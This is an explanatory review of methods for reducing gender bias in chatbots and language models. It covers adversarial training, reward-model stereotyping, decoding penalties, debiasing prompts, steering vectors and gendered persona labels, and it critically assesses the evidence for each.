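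Swapping pronouns in training data still reduces gender bias in newer models, at least on a narrow test. *Rewriting History* (2025) did this in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Models of two sizes then showed a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The test measured how well the models read sentences and did not cover the replies they write.

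### Keeping "she" and dropping "jealous"

A chatbot has to notice gender to talk sensibly about people. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove bias from replies while keeping legitimate references to the gender of the person being discussed. In their example, a message about a man who would like to visit a sports court gets the reply that he'll be a great guest. When "he" is changed to "she" in the message, the chatbot replies that she's a little jealous. The bias is in the word "jealous", since the reply should still use the correct pronoun.

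Nobody can list every word that might be biased in some context, so the system has to learn to tell biased signs of gender from legitimate ones. Liu and colleagues began by collecting sentences from Twitter that contained masculine words or feminine words, but not both. They discarded sentences that were offensive or strongly positive or negative, and those that contained words about careers or family. This left about 288,000 sentences, in which the signs of gender should, in theory, be legitimate.

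They then trained a model to compress each sentence into two lists of numbers, a gender list and a content list, and to rebuild the sentence from both. The training aimed for one classifier to identify the gender from the gender list and for another to be unable to identify it from the content list. Given a biased sentence, the model should encode "she" in the gender list and "jealous" in the content list.

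The chatbot then trains against this model, which splits up every reply it writes. The loss to minimise is

L = L(reply) + L(gender) + L(content).

L(reply) is the ordinary penalty for departing from the human reply. L(gender) is small when a classifier can tell from the gender list whether the conversation is about a man or a woman. If p is another classifier's probability of "female" based on the content list, then L(content) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, when the classifier can only guess. (The paper prints the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, which would reward certainty.) The content classifier keeps learning too, so the chatbot can't succeed just by fooling a weak classifier, and this contest is why the method is called adversarial training.

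The split left some gender information in the content list. On the Twitter data, a classifier recognised the gender 97% of the time from the gender list and 68% of the time from the content list. Liu and colleagues call the 68% slightly better than guessing, which seems to understate how much gender information remained.

To test the chatbots, they used 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in gender. These are the Twitter results, for messages about men and about women:

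| Training | Offensive replies (men / women) | Family words per 1,000 replies (men / women) | Career words per 1,000 replies (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 17.5% / 22.3% | 31.7 / 149.9 | 13.6 / 1.9 |
| Swapped copies | 30.8% / 32.1% | 3.8 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Paired words forced to be similar | 24.1% / 24.1% | 7.1 / 7.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% / 13.3% | 3.5 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

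After adversarial training, nine of the ten gaps measured on Twitter and Reddit data were no longer statistically significant. But on the Twitter data, the topic gaps closed mostly because the chatbot largely stopped mentioning the topics. Family words in replies about women fell by 97%, and career words in replies about men fell by 96%. The training succeeded if the goal is equal output, but the replies may not satisfy a user who wants to talk about a sister's job.

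The third row shows that replies can be equal for men and women and still be poor. That method makes the model's numerical representations of "he" and "she" nearly identical, so both versions of a message get the same reply. To a message about a sick boy, the model answered "I don't think she is." On the Reddit data, 48% of its replies were offensive, for men and women alike.

Swapping did worse on the Reddit data than in LIGHT, widening the gap in offensive replies from 6 percentage points to about 15.

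After adversarial training, the chatbot's replies overlapped with human replies about as much as before and used a more varied vocabulary, but no people rated them. In the published samples, the chatbot answers a message about the sick boy with "He is a very handsome man", and one about a sick girl by saying twice that she is a beautiful woman. Liu and colleagues present "handsome" and "beautiful" as the legitimate gender features they wanted to keep. Neither reply helps someone worried about a child, and complimenting girls on their looks is itself a stereotype. The system treats such compliments as legitimate because the filter covered careers and family but not appearance.

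### The same idea for voices

Those chatbots were small even for 2020. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) applied the idea to three current models that take speech as input. A classifier predicts the speaker's gender from the output of the part of the model that processes sound. Training then changes that part to make the prediction less accurate, while an ordinary language loss preserves its other abilities.

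All three models' accuracy at naming the speaker's gender fell to roughly chance, while their general understanding of audio improved or fell by less than four percentage points. Qwen3-Omni reached that level by calling 95.5% of the voices female. Nemotron 3 declined to answer 37% of the time but was right in 81% of the remaining cases, so it could evidently still detect gender.

The models stereotyped less afterwards. When choosing between words such as "collaborative" and "independent", Qwen2-Audio had picked the stereotypically masculine word for 55% of male voices and 45% of female voices. Those figures changed to 56% and 54%, so the gap nearly closed because the model chose masculine words more often for female voices.

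Two of the three models that couldn't detect a speaker's gender also used the wrong pronoun more often. Al Ali and colleagues therefore trained another version of each model to detect gender but answer like the gender-blind one. For Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron 3, more than 80% of the saved versions were more biased than the original. The best were slightly less biased, but the researchers chose them from dozens by their scores on the same bias test, so luck could explain the improvement. The researchers blame the training data, which included answers such as one saying that a speaker's "female gender" gives a nurturing tone that may sound less authoritative.

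### Repairing the labels

When a chatbot takes a style label, correcting the labels is an obvious way to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suspected that biased labels led to the soldiers and childcare workers in DASC's replies. They suggested cleaning the labels or training the model with human feedback, but tried neither.

One repair would change the question that annotators answer. Under the original rule, they judged whether the other gender would be very unlikely to say something. They could instead say whether a reply sounds like a man or a woman, and then whether the wording or a fact about the speaker's life gives that impression. Developers would keep the replies that stand out for their wording, such as "That's so sweet of you", and drop those that stand out for a fact, such as having breakfast with a boyfriend. No published test of this seems to exist, but the wording of such questions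 matters. When Dinan and colleagues had people compare chatbots, asking them to guess the speaker's gender worked better than asking about sexism or bias. The repair would remove stereotyped facts, but stereotyped manners would remain because the new labels would still reflect what annotators think women sound like.

Another repair would hide words about jobs and family from the classifier, so that it couldn't use "soldier" as evidence of a man. The closest thing anyone has tested is the filter that Liu and colleagues used, which removed whole sentences instead of single words. They tested it only as part of their full system, so its own contribution is unknown. Even with "soldier" hidden, the classifier would probably still label a reply about barracks and drill as male.

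Developers could retrain the classifier directly with counterfactual swaps. If "soldier" appears in 90 replies labelled male and 10 labelled female, adding a copy of each reply with the opposite label brings the count to 100 under each. The word's male score should then fall from about 0.9 to 0.5, and a male label would no longer favour it in weighted decoding. But if developers do this to every reply, "bro" also ends up at 0.5, and the labels no longer produce different styles. They would have to copy only the replies with stereotyped content, which again means deciding what is a way of speaking and what is an assumption about gender. I know of no test of this on a classifier that supplies style labels.

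### The same caption with the other gender

Herbert and colleagues tested gender swaps with emotion labels. They took 1,000 captions describing a person in a photo, made a male and a female version of each, and asked six models to pick the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. They counted a model as unbiased if it named each emotion equally often for men and women. They chose this 50:50 standard because nobody knows the true distribution, and they don't claim that men and women actually feel the same.

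GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gap for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed one (doubt or confusion), Mistral-7B one (pleasure), and Llama 3.3 two (anticipation and sensitivity). None of the gaps involved anger or sadness. Only three of the six models showed a significant gap, although Herbert and colleagues conclude that most are biased for at least one emotion. The four significant results in 155 comparisons are also fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. However, their test treated the two versions of a caption as unrelated, which makes small differences easier to miss.

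They then tried four remedies on Mistral-7B. The first told the model to disregard any gender bias. The second showed it two example captions, one of a woman and one of a man, each wiping their eyes and smiling at a photo, and gave both the same emotions. The third had it explain its reasoning before answering. The fourth fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotion labels.

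| Remedy | Emotions with a significant gap, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 |
| Two example captions | 5 |
| Reasoning first | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on swapped captions | 0 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude from thin evidence that training works and prompts don't. With 26 comparisons, chance alone produces about one significant gap, so finding no gaps is hardly different from finding one. The only clear result is that the example captions backfired. The researchers also didn't check whether the fine-tuned model still recognised emotions correctly, and a model that relied less on the caption would pass their test more easily.

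In a side experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with the gender removed. The copy trained on women answered "suffering" 79 times, while the copy trained on men did so 20 times. For fear, the counts were 23 and 59, and for anger they were almost equal (20 and 17). The two training sets covered different photos as well as different genders, so these gaps don't show what either gender is "supposed" to feel. But a few hundred unbalanced examples were enough to change a model's answers for more than half of the emotions.

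### When the reward prefers the stereotype

Human feedback, the other remedy that Zhang and colleagues suggested, has a problem of its own. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, which then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

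P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If a stereotyped reply scores half a point higher than an equally good alternative, the formula gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give such replies, even if no annotator meant to reward a stereotype.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. On a test that offers a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an irrelevant one, UltraRM and LLM-Blender preferred the stereotype. Three others chose about equally among the three options, which suggests poor understanding of the sentences rather than fairness. Prompts that described a persona didn't reliably help, making two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

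The problem persists in stronger models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes to their opposites, and none preferred the opposites. For race, seven models leaned toward stereotypes and seven leaned toward their opposites. Five leading models chose the gender stereotype in 52% to 67% of pairs. Models that ranked higher on the standard benchmark did not show less gender stereotyping. One bias test is also not enough, because ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five leading models but almost no preference between male and female pronouns.

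Neither paper trained a chatbot with these reward models, and their test sentences are about people rather than written in a male or female style. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that human feedback would have removed the soldiers from DASC's replies.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, write stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt left out the worker's gender, each stage of training made the model more likely to write about a woman. After preference training, the odds were 2.8 times those of the original model, enough to turn an even split into 73% women. The later versions look less male-biased by a simple count of women, but the differences between occupations remained. When the prompt stated the gender, stories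 about men became clearly more varied in content after preference training, while stories about women did not change significantly and were more uniform than those about men.

Preference training can also target gender bias directly, using pairs of answers in which the less biased one is marked as preferred. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, compared their own method with training on two such sets of pairs. For their method, they collected 3,953 descriptions of stereotypes and trained a small add-on to keep the model's answer as steady as possible when one of these descriptions appears in the prompt. The add-on switches on only when a user's message resembles a stereotype.

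Microsoft's unmodified Phi-4-mini preferred the stereotyped sentence in 59% of pairs, where 50% is ideal. The new method lowered this to 56%, while both sets of preference pairs raised it slightly. One of them, GenderAlign, also cut accuracy from 89% to 62% on questions whose answer is stated in the text. The new method left that accuracy at 90% but lost about three points on questions where the right answer is that it can't be determined. The gain on Qwen3 was only about one point. Lan and colleagues tested sentences and multiple-choice questions. We found no 2026 training method tested on chatbots with a gendered style label.

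## Mitigation when the reply is generated

Many developers can't retrain the model they build on. They can still change how the model selects words, its instructions and the styles users can choose. If they run the model themselves, they can also change its activations.

### Penalising stereotyped words

Zhang and colleagues, whose DASC system produced the soldier and the childcare worker, suggested finding biased words and penalising them during weighted decoding. They didn't test the idea or say how to find the words, but the arithmetic is simple. In logarithms, multiplying a word's probability by the classifier's score becomes addition, and the penalty is a subtracted term:

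score(word) = log P(word | context) + α log P(label | word) − β b(word, label)

Here b measures how stereotyped the word is under that label, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting from a number's logarithm divides the number itself, so a penalty of 1.39 divides the word's probability by 4.

Suppose a chatbot with a female label is about to name its job, and without the label, "nurse" and "driver" would be equally likely. If the classifier's female scores are 0.8 for "nurse" and 0.2 for "driver", then at α = 1 the label makes "nurse" four times as likely as "driver". A penalty of 1.39 on "nurse" makes them equally likely again, while a penalty of 2 makes "nurse" about half as likely as "driver".

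The penalty has to depend on the label. If the male scores are the reverse of the female ones (0.2 for "nurse" and 0.8 for "driver"), a male label makes "driver" four times as likely as "nurse", and a flat penalty of 1.39 on "nurse" raises that to 16 times. The same penalty makes the two words equally likely for the female persona, but the odds of "nurse" against "driver" still differ between the personas by a factor of 16, as they did before.

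Choosing which words to penalise is harder than choosing the penalty. A person has to do it because, as with retraining the classifier, treating every gendered word alike would remove "bro" along with "soldier" and leave no gendered style.

Even a good word list would miss stereotypes that no single word carries. A female-style chatbot might answer a question about buying a car with "I'd better ask at home before I spend that much", where every word is harmless on its own. A penalty on listed words would also interfere with legitimate uses. If a user says she is a nurse and asks about night shifts, the chatbot should be free to use the word "nurse".

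*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) tested a related method that takes context into account. A second model, the judge, rates each word for fairness and fluency as the first model generates it. If the judge rates a word as unfair, it outputs an explanation and the first model generates another word. When GPT-4o-mini filled a gap in each of 100 English sentences, this method raised the average fairness score from 0.52 to 0.92 out of 1. Picking the best of several candidate words, without an explanation, raised it to only 0.57.

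Free text was harder. On ten prompts, each continued for 20 words, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65. But three smaller models lost much of their fluency, probably because checking every word broke up their sentences.

The scores also depend on a questionable idea of fairness. One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering the operating room and breaks off after "the nurses look to". GPT-4o-mini first continued with "him", which scored 0.30, and after the critique with "her", which scored 1.00. But a surgeon can be a man, and always making surgeons women would be just as one-sided. GPT-4o-mini also judged every test, including those of its own writing, and no people rated the results. Raheem says debiasing single words doesn't fix the underlying problem.

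### Telling the model not to stereotype

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore bias, but the evidence that this works is weak. Herbert and colleagues found that asking a model to disregard gender bias had no measurable effect in emotion recognition, and tests on fictional people have had no better results.

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked models to brainstorm user profiles, each with a name, gender, job, main interest and other details. They measured how strongly two attributes go together with Cramér's V:

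V = √( χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)) )

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories for the two attributes, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the attributes were independent. V is 0 if the two attributes, such as gender and job, are unrelated, and 1 if the link is as strong as possible. Across 12 models, gender was strongly linked to both job and interest. Men clustered in technical and manual work, and women in care and creative work.

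The researchers then added a request for diversity that ended "Avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive". None of the 16 attribute pairs they measured improved significantly, including gender with job (p = 0.86) and gender with interest (p = 0.29).

That comparison covers only six models, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but there is little sign of one. Cao and colleagues describe a test for a reduction in bias, in which a p-value above 0.5 would mean that bias went up on average. On that reading, it went up for 14 of the 16 pairs. The instruction did have an effect, but it did not reliably reduce bias. When the six models were ranked by the link between gender and job, the ranking after the change bore almost no relation to the ranking before it.

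*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published debiasing prompts and found that none consistently kept models' existing biases out of their answers across models. With one of the prompts, Llama 3 70B rewrote the sentences it was given and never answered the question. The tests may be part of the problem. In an example from *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to complete a sentence saying that girls tend to be more ___ than boys with "soft", "determined" or "fish", which leaves a model that follows an instruction to be unbiased with no good option.

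Changing how the prompt introduces the persona works better than adding a warning. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as people of various races and genders. Some prompts stated the identity ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some implied it with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), and others used an interview format in which the persona had already answered a question about gender. They counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white people or men. For white women these included "blonde", "slender" and "yoga", and for white men "stubble", "beer" and "computer".

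Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. The improvement can't be due only to "Ms." being a weaker cue to gender, because the interview states the gender explicitly and still helped. However, the counts combine race and gender, so they don't show how much of the improvement concerns gender alone. Using surnames also introduced errors, since the models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as belonging to residents of France.

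### Steering the activations

A steering vector bypasses the wording of the prompt. To compute one, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in a trait, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation (high in the trait) − average activation (low in the trait)

During generation, they add αv to the activations at that layer.

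*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, from September 2026, studies steering for empathy in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers computed separate vectors for three parts of empathy: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding, and asking the person to say more. Each vector came from 200 replies to people seeking emotional support, 100 that had the quality and 100 that lacked it. A classifier scored the models' new replies from 0 to 2 on each part.

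They also gave the models personas. The table compares each persona's score for acknowledging feelings with that of a neutral persona ("You are a person"). The last row shows the effect of adding the matching vector at α = 1 with no persona.

| Change | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male persona | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.165 |
| Female persona | +0.03 | −0.055 | −0.03 |
| Steering vector, no persona | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |

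All three models acknowledged feelings less with the male persona than with the neutral or female one. With 200 posts per persona, chance could nearly explain Llama's drop, but Qwen's is too large for that. By comparison, telling Qwen to be a cynical person lowered its score by 0.735.

The obvious repair, adding the empathy vector whenever the persona is male, would leave much of what the persona changes inside the model unaffected. The researchers measured how much of the shift in activations caused by a persona lies along three empathy directions. Averaged over ten personas, which also covered race, job and politics, the three directions together accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the shift's squared length, or about a sixth of its length.

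This figure alone doesn't prove that steering would fail, since much of what a persona changes may be unrelated to empathy. A developer could, in principle, tune α separately for each persona until the average scores matched. But when the researchers checked this directly, by steering three personas on Llama, all three became more empathetic and the gap between two of them grew. The neutral persona's score rose from 1.14 to 1.26, while that of a "black person" rose only from 1.03 to 1.08. The researchers ran no other direct check and did not repeat this one for gender.

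Steering also has side effects. On Llama, adding the vector for asking questions raised the question-asking score by 0.57 but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. For these reasons, the researchers advise against using a single vector to remove bias. They also note that subtracting the same vectors makes a chatbot colder, and that they did not have people rate the replies.

### Steering only when a detector fires

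Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, built a vector to target bias directly. They took 110 multiple-choice questions whose text doesn't give enough information to answer them, such as whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting. They paired each question with a stereotyped answer and with "not enough information", and averaged the differences in activations between the two to get the vector. A simple classifier checks the activations, and the system adds the vector only if the classifier detects bias.

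Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ, a standard set of such questions, fell from 71% to 62% with the vector always on, but rose to 90% with the detector. The detector had probably seen most of the test questions, because its training data included 58,492 BBQ examples, the same number as in the test. The results on UNQOVER, a different set of unanswerable questions, are a fairer guide. The last column of the table gives GPT-4's rating of stereotyping in longer texts, from 0 to 100.

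| Model | UNQOVER accuracy | Stereotyping in open text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 7% → 20% | 21.2 → 20.4 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 34% → 53% | 23.4 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 21% → 58% | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 16% → 43% | 17.7 → 15.5 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 41% → 49% | 20.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 33% → 54% | 22.8 → 21.9 |

FairSteer clearly makes models more willing to say that they don't know, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Its effect on free text varies much more, from almost nothing in Llama 3 to a drop of six points in the larger Vicuna. Chatbot replies are free text, and a persona can rarely give "not enough information" as a sensible reply. Li and colleagues did not test personas or gendered styles. They also warn that the vector can only be as good as the pairs used to build it, and those pairs come from quiz questions about situations such as forgotten meetings, which don't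 resemble a chat with a boyfriend persona.

### Using gender vectors to find bias

Steering may be more useful for finding bias than for removing it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used steering vectors to audit models on simulated decisions about court cases, credit scores, college admissions and medical diagnoses. Audits usually rely on counterfactual swaps, but a model can pass one and still respond to other words that suggest a gender.

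Cyberey and colleagues therefore took the explicit gender words out of the input and changed the gender inside the model. They first removed whatever part of the activations lay along the gender vector, then added the vector back at strengths running from one gender to the other:

h′ = (h − the part of h along v) + λv

A decision that changes with λ depends on what the model represents as gender. The audits found substantial dependence even where the swaps showed little or none. A different way of changing the input text then confirmed risks that the ordinary swaps had missed.

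The gender vector deliberately includes associations such as stereotyped jobs and traits, as well as words like "she". This makes the audit more thorough but harder to interpret, because a diagnosis that changes with λ might depend more on an associated trait than on gender itself. For a chatbot with a gendered style, the same audit could check whether the advice stays the same as λ varies. Changes in tone would have to be allowed, since a gender label is supposed to cause them.

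### Obeying a gender label without stereotyping

That exemption points to a conflict that no technique can remove. Labelling a chatbot's replies male or female has an effect only if readers can tell the two apart, so something must appear more often under one label than the other. Anyone who judges bias by equal output will count that difference as bias. Removing every gender cue would meet that standard, but the replies would no longer follow the label.

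Developers can only choose which differences to allow. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) tries to remove stereotyped associations, such as those attached to many job titles, while keeping factual gender, as in the word "king". The method alters the model and was tested on general language tasks and translation, not chat, but the distinction is also useful for chatbot replies. A chatbot labelled female can have a woman's name and refer to itself as a woman when the subject comes up. In Polish, where past-tense verbs change with the speaker's gender, it can use the feminine forms. It can do all this without being given a caring job or saying "aww" often.

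But such a chatbot would rarely seem female in English, because most replies contain no word that depends on the speaker's gender. A developer who wants the gender to show in every message has to exaggerate the chatbot's manner, which makes the stereotype hard to avoid.

### Asking for "warm" instead of "female"

A chatbot often doesn't need a gender. A developer who specifies "female" may want warm, patient replies, and can ask for those traits directly. Others can then examine which traits were requested, and a user who dislikes warmth can reduce it without changing the chatbot's gender.

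Giving a model personality traits doesn't reliably make it fairer, though. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, told three models to be high or low in each of six traits, including agreeableness and honesty. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire changed as instructed, but their scores on other traits changed too, often in ways that don't match how traits go together in people. On questions with too little information to answer, none of the personas reliably reduced stereotyped answers, and some increased them.

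Feng and colleagues also measured how positive the models' texts about different groups were. A friendlier persona can raise every group's score by the same amount, which makes the text nicer to read but leaves the gaps between groups unchanged. They found this kind of shift in tone, and the gaps did not consistently narrow.

This is evidence against using trait words to remove bias a model already has. Replacing a gender label with trait words requires only that "warm" not reintroduce "female", and the evidence on that is mixed. Some participants in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment found the feminine chats warm, so some users may well perceive a warm chatbot as a woman. In speech systems, trait words also changed the gender of the voice, though not always as the stereotype predicts. Smith and colleagues' "Rustic" chatbot had no gender label but still invented a childhood in the south, so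 trait words can also introduce biographical details.

A reader who hears a warm reply as feminine is still better off than one who gets a reply about boyfriends, because the warm reply makes no claim about the chatbot's gender and assumes nothing about the user's. The reader still brings an association between women and warmth to the chat, and the chatbot may or may not strengthen it. A useful test would tell a text chatbot only to be warm, or only to be brief, and count how often it gives itself a gender, a partner or a stereotyped job. No one seems to have published such a test.

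A neutral default has a similar problem, because whether a reply counts as neutral depends on the measure. Readers rated chats meant to be gender-neutral as slightly masculine. In the empathy study, by contrast, the neutral "person" acknowledged feelings about as much as the female persona did, and more than the male one. The speech systems that Kuan and Lee tested favoured one gender even without any instruction. A developer can't assume that replies will be gender-neutral just because the prompt has no gender label, and has to check with the people who will use the product.

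If users choose the chatbot's gender, nobody gets a gendered style they didn't ask for, and the chatbot doesn't have to guess the user's gender. But a user who picks "female" for a companion app gets whatever the model associates with the word, which may include a childcare job the user didn't choose. The app could instead ask for a name and pronouns separately from warmth, humour or directness, much as Alexa+ separates its voices from its styles. The results from Lutz and colleagues give some reason to think that a name and title would bring in fewer stereotypes than "You are a woman", though they tested self-descriptions, not conversations. Some users who ask for a girlfriend may also want the stereotype, including the "besties" and the "aww".
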